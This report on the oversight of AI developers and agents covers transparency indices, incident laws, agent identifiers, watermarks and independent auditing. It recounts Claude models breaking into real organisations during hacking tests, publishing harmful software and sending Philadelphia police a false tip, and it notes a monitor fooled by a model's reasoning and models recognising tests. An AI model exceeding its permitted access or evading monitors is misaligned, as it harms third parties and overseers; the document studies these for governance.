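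The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first index in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, notes that the 2025 index was the first to change the criteria. It also included some companies for the first time, so the fall overstates how much more secretive companies became. But some companies did stop publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

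Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. Regulators need the information about use to judge how much misuse there is. Companies that published their models' weights weren't always open about other things. Two of them, IBM and AI21 Labs, scored an average of 81, but the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

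Information about AI agents is patchier still. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They relied on public documents and gave developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but did not test the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and 135 of those gaps were among the 240 entries on safety. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

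*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance a year earlier, with ample information about what agents could do and little about safety. The selection criteria changed between the two editions, so comparing them doesn't show whether disclosure improved.

Published documents remain useful after a model's release because defenders can read what the model could do in its developer's tests. But as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, users can get more out of a model by giving it more computing time or better tools. Google, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger to make Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown software flaw. A developer can't test every such combination in advance, and won't hear about the ones people build privately around a downloaded model.

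### Incident reports

An incident report describes a particular harm or near miss, so it can reveal problems that tests before release didn't. Some public databases accept submissions from anyone. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Console Reportedly Generated Phantom Legal Quotations in Trump Layoffs Court Filing* concerns a lawyer who used Anthropic's AI to draft a court document and filed it with invented quotations. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records break-ins that Anthropic had already announced. Such databases make patterns easier to see, but they can't force anyone to report an incident, and they miss incidents that nobody has noticed.

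California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some reports compulsory. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incidents that count are narrow:

- someone steals or tampers with model weights, and this leads to death or injury
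- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Large developers that break the law face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state.

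New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code that companies can sign to show compliance sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

It is too early to say how well these laws work. California must publish anonymised annual summaries of the reports it receives, but only from 2027. The European Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

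None of the laws requires an individual who runs a downloaded model to report anything. A developer of an open-weight model that is large enough for the law to cover must still report any incident it discovers, but it has few ways of discovering one on somebody else's computer.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company knows but hasn't published. Agreements never to criticise the company silence the people best placed to contradict its public account. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the threat.

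SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to California's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the company's response. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

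The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general rules against retaliation have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. Someone in San Francisco can use the channel, but European employment rules would do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

Whistleblowers are useful wherever a group works on something secret, including at a company developing an open-weight model and occasionally in a criminal gang, but not when somebody works alone.

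### Monitoring by developers

The developer of a closed model can search its users' activity for signs of misuse, close accounts and warn the police or the victims. Anthropic (2026) published a report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. The company gave each group of offenders a code name and estimated how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of their operations. No outsider could have written this report, because only Anthropic holds the records.

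A weakness of developers' reports on AI misuse is that the developer decides which cases to publish and in how much detail. Other companies can search their own systems for an intruder described in a report only if it includes technical traces, such as the addresses the intruder used. Monitoring also requires the developer to read or scan private conversations, most of which are harmless.

Intruders who know that a closed model's developer is watching have a good reason to switch to a downloaded model, which its developer can't monitor. They lose less capability by switching as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Goemans and colleagues note that extra computing time can narrow the gap further. They suggest governing cloud companies as well as models, which would restore some monitoring on rented machines.

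### Identifiers and records for AI agents

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has worked with colleagues on ways to see what agents do and who is behind them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes three measures: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, monitoring that flags problems as they occur, and activity logs that investigators can examine afterwards. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give a separate identifier to each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can work for different people on different tasks.

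An identifier could work much like a car's number plate:

1. A company that provides agents checks who the user is and issues an identifier to the user's agent.
2. The agent attaches the identifier and a digital signature to its requests.
3. A website checks the signature against a public key, which shows that nobody has forged the identifier.
4. If the agent does harm, the website reports the identifier to the company.
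5. The company looks up the user and the agent's activity log, and gives them to the police if the law requires it.

The website doesn't need to know the user's name unless something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and colleagues, calls the link between an agent and a legally responsible person "identity binding". It also describes other shared systems, including certificates for an agent's properties, channels for reporting incidents, and ways to undo an agent's actions.

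Few agents came close to this at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that only one of 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven had published stable identifying details that websites could check, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. For 21 agents, the researchers found no sign that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI.

Identifiers are of little use until most agents have them. Suppose a website receives 300 visits a day from agents. If 10% carry an identifier, 270 do not, so an unidentified visitor that behaves like software is not unusual. If 90% carry one, only 30 do not, which is few enough for the site to examine or block. But websites have little reason to check for identifiers while few agents carry them, and developers have little reason to add them while few websites check. A large platform or a government could change this by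 requiring identifiers for sensitive actions, such as publishing software.

People who run their own agents can leave the identifier out. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and online services could refuse to deal with agents that lack one. This would push ordinary users to include it, but it would also somewhat reduce privacy and give a few large companies more power over who may use the internet. It would do less against intruders, since someone who breaks in through a software flaw bypasses the sign-in page.

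Activity logs have a similar problem. A suspect can easily delete or alter a log on their computer. A log is much better evidence if someone else holds a copy, or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. The maintainer whom an OpenClaw agent attacked could read everything the agent had published, but the operator controlled the computer that ran it and any logs stored there.

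### Marks on AI content

Marks can show that AI produced a text, image or recording. One kind is a signed label attached to the file. Anyone can read the label, but taking a screenshot often removes it. Another kind is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can work for text. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses a secret key to sort its vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes green words slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. If T is the number of words and G is the number of green ones, the test is

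z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words. If it contains 140, the z-score is 5.7, which would occur by chance in roughly one in 100 million texts. Paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and a short message may have too few words for a reliable test.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark the output of new AI systems in a form that machines can detect. Companies that host a model can do this for every user. But people who run a model on their own machines control the software that adds the mark and can switch it off. In Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open-weight image generator, they could do so by deleting a single line of code. Developers can also train a watermark into the weights, but further training may erase it.

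Marks help people identify AI content only when it comes from companies that follow the rules, so unmarked content may still be AI-generated. Marks are useful for faked photographs and voices, but they hardly help with software attacks, because an intruder doesn't need to publish any content.

### When Claude acted on real systems

The incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and October 2026 involved a closed model, a cooperative developer and complete records, yet most went unnoticed for months.

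OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during the 141,006 test runs the company checked. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one case, the model also published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. The library's automatic checks removed the software after about an hour.

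| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Break-ins at three organisations | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October |

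The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found them only after a rival's announcement prompted it to look. Its first search missed the January break-in because it overlooked a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

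Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that Claude's statements about its beliefs had not justified such strong claims about what it believed. The first account was more comfortable for the company, and outsiders had no records to challenge it with. Anthropic did publish the transcript of the most worrying case, which let other researchers check part of its analysis. Members of Congress who had asked for more information complained that the company had not provided it.

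Reading more records might not have been enough. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitoring systems on the incidents, it missed the case with the harmful software because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Other monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

A further incident came to light because a government tester had its own records. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In this case, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report, so readers could compare two accounts of the incident.

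The false tip did the least damage but shows the delay most clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

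The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter had prevented any harm to the investigation, but it couldn't show that an AI had written the message or who was responsible. An agent identifier on the form could have given the police that information on the day the tip arrived.

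Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with other cases in which Claude had got round restrictions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, but without the names the public has to rely on the company's judgement that the effects were minimal. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had earlier paused some training and hacking tests.

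California's reporting rule would probably not have required Anthropic to disclose any of this. The company reported no deaths or injuries, and in the four break-ins it found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. A rule that also covered unauthorised access to outside systems would have applied to the break-ins, but the time limit for reporting them would have started only when Anthropic discovered them. Regulators could reduce the delay by requiring developers to review the records of risky tests within a few days.

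### When the operator is hidden

When an intruder uses a downloaded model, investigators have to start with the victims, whose systems may record when the intruder connected, from which address, and what the intruder copied or changed. These records help only if somebody checks them before they are deleted. The security company Mandiant found that 57% of the organisations in its 2024 investigations first learned of a break-in from an outsider.

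European rules on network security require hospitals and many other important organisations to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. One hospital's report may contain little more than an internet address. An agency that receives 20 reports with the same address can tell that one operation is behind the incidents, warn other hospitals and ask the company that owns the address to preserve its records.

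The hosting company may know who rented the computer, how they paid and when they logged in. But the intruder could have used a stolen identity, or gone through several rented machines in different countries, in which case the police may have to request records for each one. Some hosts keep few records, and some foreign governments don't cooperate.

Payments can provide another trail, since criminals who demand a ransom eventually want to spend it. After the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoins to extortionists in May 2021, the FBI traced the money through the public record of transactions and seized 63.7 of the bitcoins about a month later. An exchange that converts such money into dollars may also have checked its customer's identity. But an intruder who only wants to steal secrets or cause damage may never ask for money.

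None of this evidence depends on who developed the model, so it remains available as open weights spread. The police can prosecute an intruder without knowing whether AI was involved. But unless they seize the intruder's computer, they may never find out which model the intruder used. Then no one can hold the developer accountable, and other potential victims don't learn which capability to prepare for.

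## Choosing auditors and checking their work

Examiners with access to Anthropic's records could have challenged its first explanation of its models' break-ins before the company corrected it. Governments employ few people who can do this work, so several proposals assign it to private companies and nonprofits. Someone then has to identify the examiners who will do the work well and not go easy on developers.

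### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It would work roughly like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome. The government licenses several of them in each field.
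3. Every firm in the field has to hire one.
4. The private regulator supervises the firm in detail. The contract and the government's authorisation let it impose requirements and collect fines.
5. The government monitors the results, and private regulators that stop achieving the outcome lose their licences.

Private regulators would compete for clients, for example on price or on how little they disrupt a client's work. Hadfield and Clark do not want them to compete on how well they protect the public, because the licence sets that standard. A private regulator could hire specialists at market salaries and change its methods without waiting for a legislature.

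The proposal depends on the government's ability to measure the outcome, which is hard when the worst accidents are rare. Suppose good supervision keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and lax supervision lets it rise to 1%. A lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years, and it would probably attract clients by being cheaper and less demanding than its competitors. The government could instead measure something it can observe more often, such as the share of trial attacks that a developer's safeguards stop, but then it has to know that this measure tracks the danger it cares about.

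### Bills for independent verification

Legislators have since considered a looser version, in which a private body called an independent verification organisation checks AI models against a standard. An early attempt, California's SB 813, did not pass in 2025. It originally offered developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if an approved body had certified their models. That would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but if a body certified a model carelessly, people injured as a result would have found it harder to win compensation.

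By late 2026 the idea had led to more studies and bills than working systems. A Virginia law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only requires a state commission to examine whether a framework for such organisations is feasible. In New York, a bill printed in May would add third-party verification to the state's safety rules for large developers (New York State Senate, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to its sponsors' release, *What They’re Saying*. Illinois went further in May 2026 with a law requiring yearly third-party audits.

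The sharpest dispute was in Massachusetts, over whether outsiders should audit the company or test the model. An auditor checks whether a developer follows its safety plan, while a tester finds out what the model can do. A developer with a weak plan could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* would require a yearly audit. The auditor would need proven competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety, and could see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Anthropic supported a stronger version. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* in July, that version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings, and let the state attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a bill with none of these provisions.

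By September the proposed interval was four months. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, says that OpenAI wrote to legislators in August asking them to copy Illinois instead. OpenAI later said that it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments. Google objected that no testing standards existed, so developers could not know what would count as compliance. A conference committee still had to decide whether to keep the requirement.

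Two trade associations for technology companies, CCIA and SIIA (2026), had raised a similar objection to audits in July. They asked whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would apply, who would keep them consistent and whether Massachusetts would need to license them. They wanted the state to study these questions before it required anything.

These are fair questions, but a legislature that waits for complete standards may wait a long time, because examiners develop standards largely by doing the work. The interval between tests also matters. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so by the time a yearly test finds a capability, anyone could already be able to download a model that has it. Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour the stronger bill, because it was about to invite outside examiners anyway and the law would have imposed similar costs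 on its rivals.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required plants that were likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Its pollution board certified the auditors and could revoke their certification, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

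Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years, 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 under new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- Each plant received an auditor at random.
- Auditors drew a fixed fee from a common pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
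- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit, which suggests that auditors made up numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

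Plants under the new rules then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board once it received accurate reports.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much either random assignment or repeat checks would have achieved without the other. It does show that certification is not enough. Gujarat's auditors already had licences they could lose, much as Hadfield and Clark propose, and most violations still went unreported.

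### What carries over to AI

Payment from a common pool would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge every large developer a fee and pay the examiners itself. Random assignment is harder because few organisations can examine a frontier model. If there are only four or five, each developer will keep getting the same ones. Examiners also specialise, so an expert in biology can't replace an expert in a model's internal workings. The government could at least choose the examiner, so that developers can't pick a lenient one.

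The repeat checks are the hardest to transfer to AI. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Nobody has a comparable instrument for misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developer didn't intend. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and examiners may disagree only because they tried different situations.

This makes false reports much harder to catch. Suppose an auditor misreports a share f of its findings, a checker repeats n of them at random, and each repeat exposes a false finding with probability q. The chance of catching at least one is

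1 − (1 − f × q)^n

If 30% of an auditor's findings are false and a checker repeats ten of them with a test that always exposes false ones, the chance of catching at least one false finding is 97%. If the test exposes a false finding only one time in ten, that chance falls to 26%.

The problem is smaller for hacking. A second examiner can run the same model against the same simulated network and count how often it gets in, as AISI does. The examiner needs enough attempts to rule out luck. Auditing a model for hacking ability is therefore much closer to what Gujarat's auditors did than auditing it for misalignment is.

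Another way to check examiners, where no instrument exists, is to plant a fault and see who finds it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A government could use such exercises to license examiners, though a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

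Gujarat also had a board that could act on what it learned. Truthful reports about an AI developer would do less good if nobody could order the developer to change anything.

### Examiners inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside examiners continuing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until then, examiners had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also come from a company's own procedures, for example if its monitors miss part of what its models do internally.

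Anthropic began with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Their terms differ considerably.

| Examiner | Task and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, with access like an employee's | The company has no veto but can require some redactions |
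| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, within agreed limits | The company can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
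| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic no longer has a veto over publication. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

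OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing rather than in a publicly available product.

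Apollo's staff can't publish what they learn in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this condition and adds that Apollo is allowed to disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential. Accountants do something similar when they issue a qualified opinion to tell investors that they could not check part of the books.

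Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule would discourage the people an examiner most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible examiners, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

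An auditor's independence also depends on money and personal ties. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating if it lost a developer's goodwill, but it would still need that developer's permission to do the same work.

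Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded examiners to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have a government's legal powers behind them. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

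Gyges is right about authority, but an examiner without power can still do useful work by discovering that a company's account is wrong and telling people who have power. METR's published reviews can show whether it does this.

Staff numbers may become less of a problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. It also says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. Letting a developer select its examiner and help finance the field is uncomfortably close to Gujarat's old rules, particularly when the examiner is a consulting firm with other business to win.

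### METR's review of October 2026

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. The argument's eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knows about. The report also lists its own weaknesses, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

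Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to Anthropic's success in training the models to behave well.

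That is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, a more capable model with the same aims might also be safe. But safety that comes from a lack of ability gives no assurance about more capable models, which Anthropic releases every few months.

METR called the evidence about the models' aims "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Some examples that appear only in the private version of the report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version would therefore have been more reassured than METR was.

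The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could test the report's reasoning but not inspect the records behind it. They had agreed to the work before the terms of 15 October, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

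METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence before while accepting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk even without that error. METR would probably have rejected the claim based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

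In November, METR had more access and reached a finding less comfortable for Anthropic. The company shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Three reviews are too few to prove much about the effect of access, and they covered different questions. Still, an examiner that wanted only to please Anthropic is unlikely to have published any of them.

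The reviews cannot show whether METR missed something, because nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the work. In Gujarat, a plant owner could not hide a falsified reading from someone who measured the same chimney again. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several developers, had a similar limit because each participant approved which of its private information METR could disclose. A second examiner, chosen by a government and given the same access, would be the closest equivalent to measuring the chimney again.

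### Models without an examiner

All of these arrangements cover a few companies that give examiners access, and the state and federal bills would add only other large developers. Open-weight models are easier to examine in one way, because anyone can test them without asking. Between February and June 2025, METR published three reports on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series without either company's involvement. But METR could not see how the companies had trained the models or used them internally.

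The number of models is a bigger obstacle. The Centre for Future Generations counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take six people four months, or two person-years. Giving the same attention to 1% of those models would take 4,000 person-years. Most of the models are small or nearly identical to others, so examiners could concentrate on the original models and the most popular modified versions, and use automatic tests for the rest. They could also test how cheaply someone can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, so that defenders learn something about versions that don't exist yet.

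Auditing hosts that sell access to open-weight models is also practical. A government could require each host to hire a licensed examiner to check how it identifies customers and responds to complaints. These audits would cover many users of modified models without requiring anyone to examine every modification. They would not cover models that people retrain and run privately.

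## Relying on rivals to check one another

No government could hire an examiner for every capable model. But most AI developers have competitors who can find their mistakes and sometimes have a reason to look. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own models, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A month later, Anthropic searched its old test records because OpenAI had just announced the break-in at Hugging Face. Some writers conclude that spreading AI widely is itself a form of oversight, because everyone who gains a capability can also watch the others who have it.

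### David Brin's rival AIs

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul* (2023) that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete under rules that limit cheating. Lawyers face opposing lawyers, companies face competitors, and experts challenge other experts. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and thinks it could also restrain AI systems that work too fast for people to follow.

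It would not work with AI as most people imagine it. Brin describes three common pictures. In one, a few large institutions control all AI, like feudal lords. In another, AI programs copy themselves without limit, which he compares to chaos. In the last, they merge into a single despot. None of these leaves separate individuals who could accuse one another, so he wants AI systems to become distinct individuals of roughly equal strength. His scheme has five parts:

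1. Each highly capable AI keeps a small identifying core, which he calls a soul kernel, in one particular piece of hardware.
2. Anyone who deals with the AI can query the core to confirm which AI it is.
3. A less capable AI needs a registered one to vouch for it.
4. People, companies and other AIs refuse to do business with an AI that has no valid core.
5. An AI that exposes another's wrongdoing earns more memory, processing power or other resources.

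The core works like a driving licence, and the AI can do most of its computing elsewhere. Brin ties the core to hardware because he expects clever programs to forge any purely digital identity. He also thinks a refusal to do business could spread much faster than legislation. He declines to say how a court for AIs would work, and he admits he does not know whether the whole scheme would work.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers that would lead investigators to a person or company. Brin would instead hold the AI itself to account, although software may be unable to experience punishment. A program trained to seek resources might still avoid conduct that makes it lose them, whether or not it experiences the loss. But Brin's scheme would then depend on what the developer trained the program to seek.

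### Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme in 2023 that relies less on the behaviour of AI systems. He updated it in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up the development of technologies that protect more than they harm, without giving central authorities more power. His examples include better indoor air filtering, monitoring waste water for new diseases, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from public instructions.

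Buterin, a prominent advocate of dispersed power, argues that a free, decentralised society does best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he expects people to fight until the strongest of them rules, or until someone offers protection and stays in charge permanently. He therefore thinks dispersing power is not enough, and criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence.

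Buterin also distrusts central control, because whoever holds it can be the source of the danger. Safety laws, for example, usually exempt the military, which he thinks is the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI.

The objection he found most compelling is that such AI may arrive within a few years, before the defences are ready. His main answer is to hold users, developers and companies that offer AI as a service liable. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and power companies a strong reason to secure their systems, but a clinic without the money for good security could not afford the damages either.

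If liability proved too weak, Buterin would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies provide new signatures each week. The bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two by withholding their signatures. They could not favour one company, because each signature would apply to all the hardware at once. But any one of the three could shut down all the hardware, so the emergency plan would be highly centralised.

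### Madison's branches and Ostrom's farmers

The political theory behind these proposals is much older. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, attributes the survival of the United States to its checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. He concludes that nobody, including a well-behaved AI, should have "a monopoly on intelligence".

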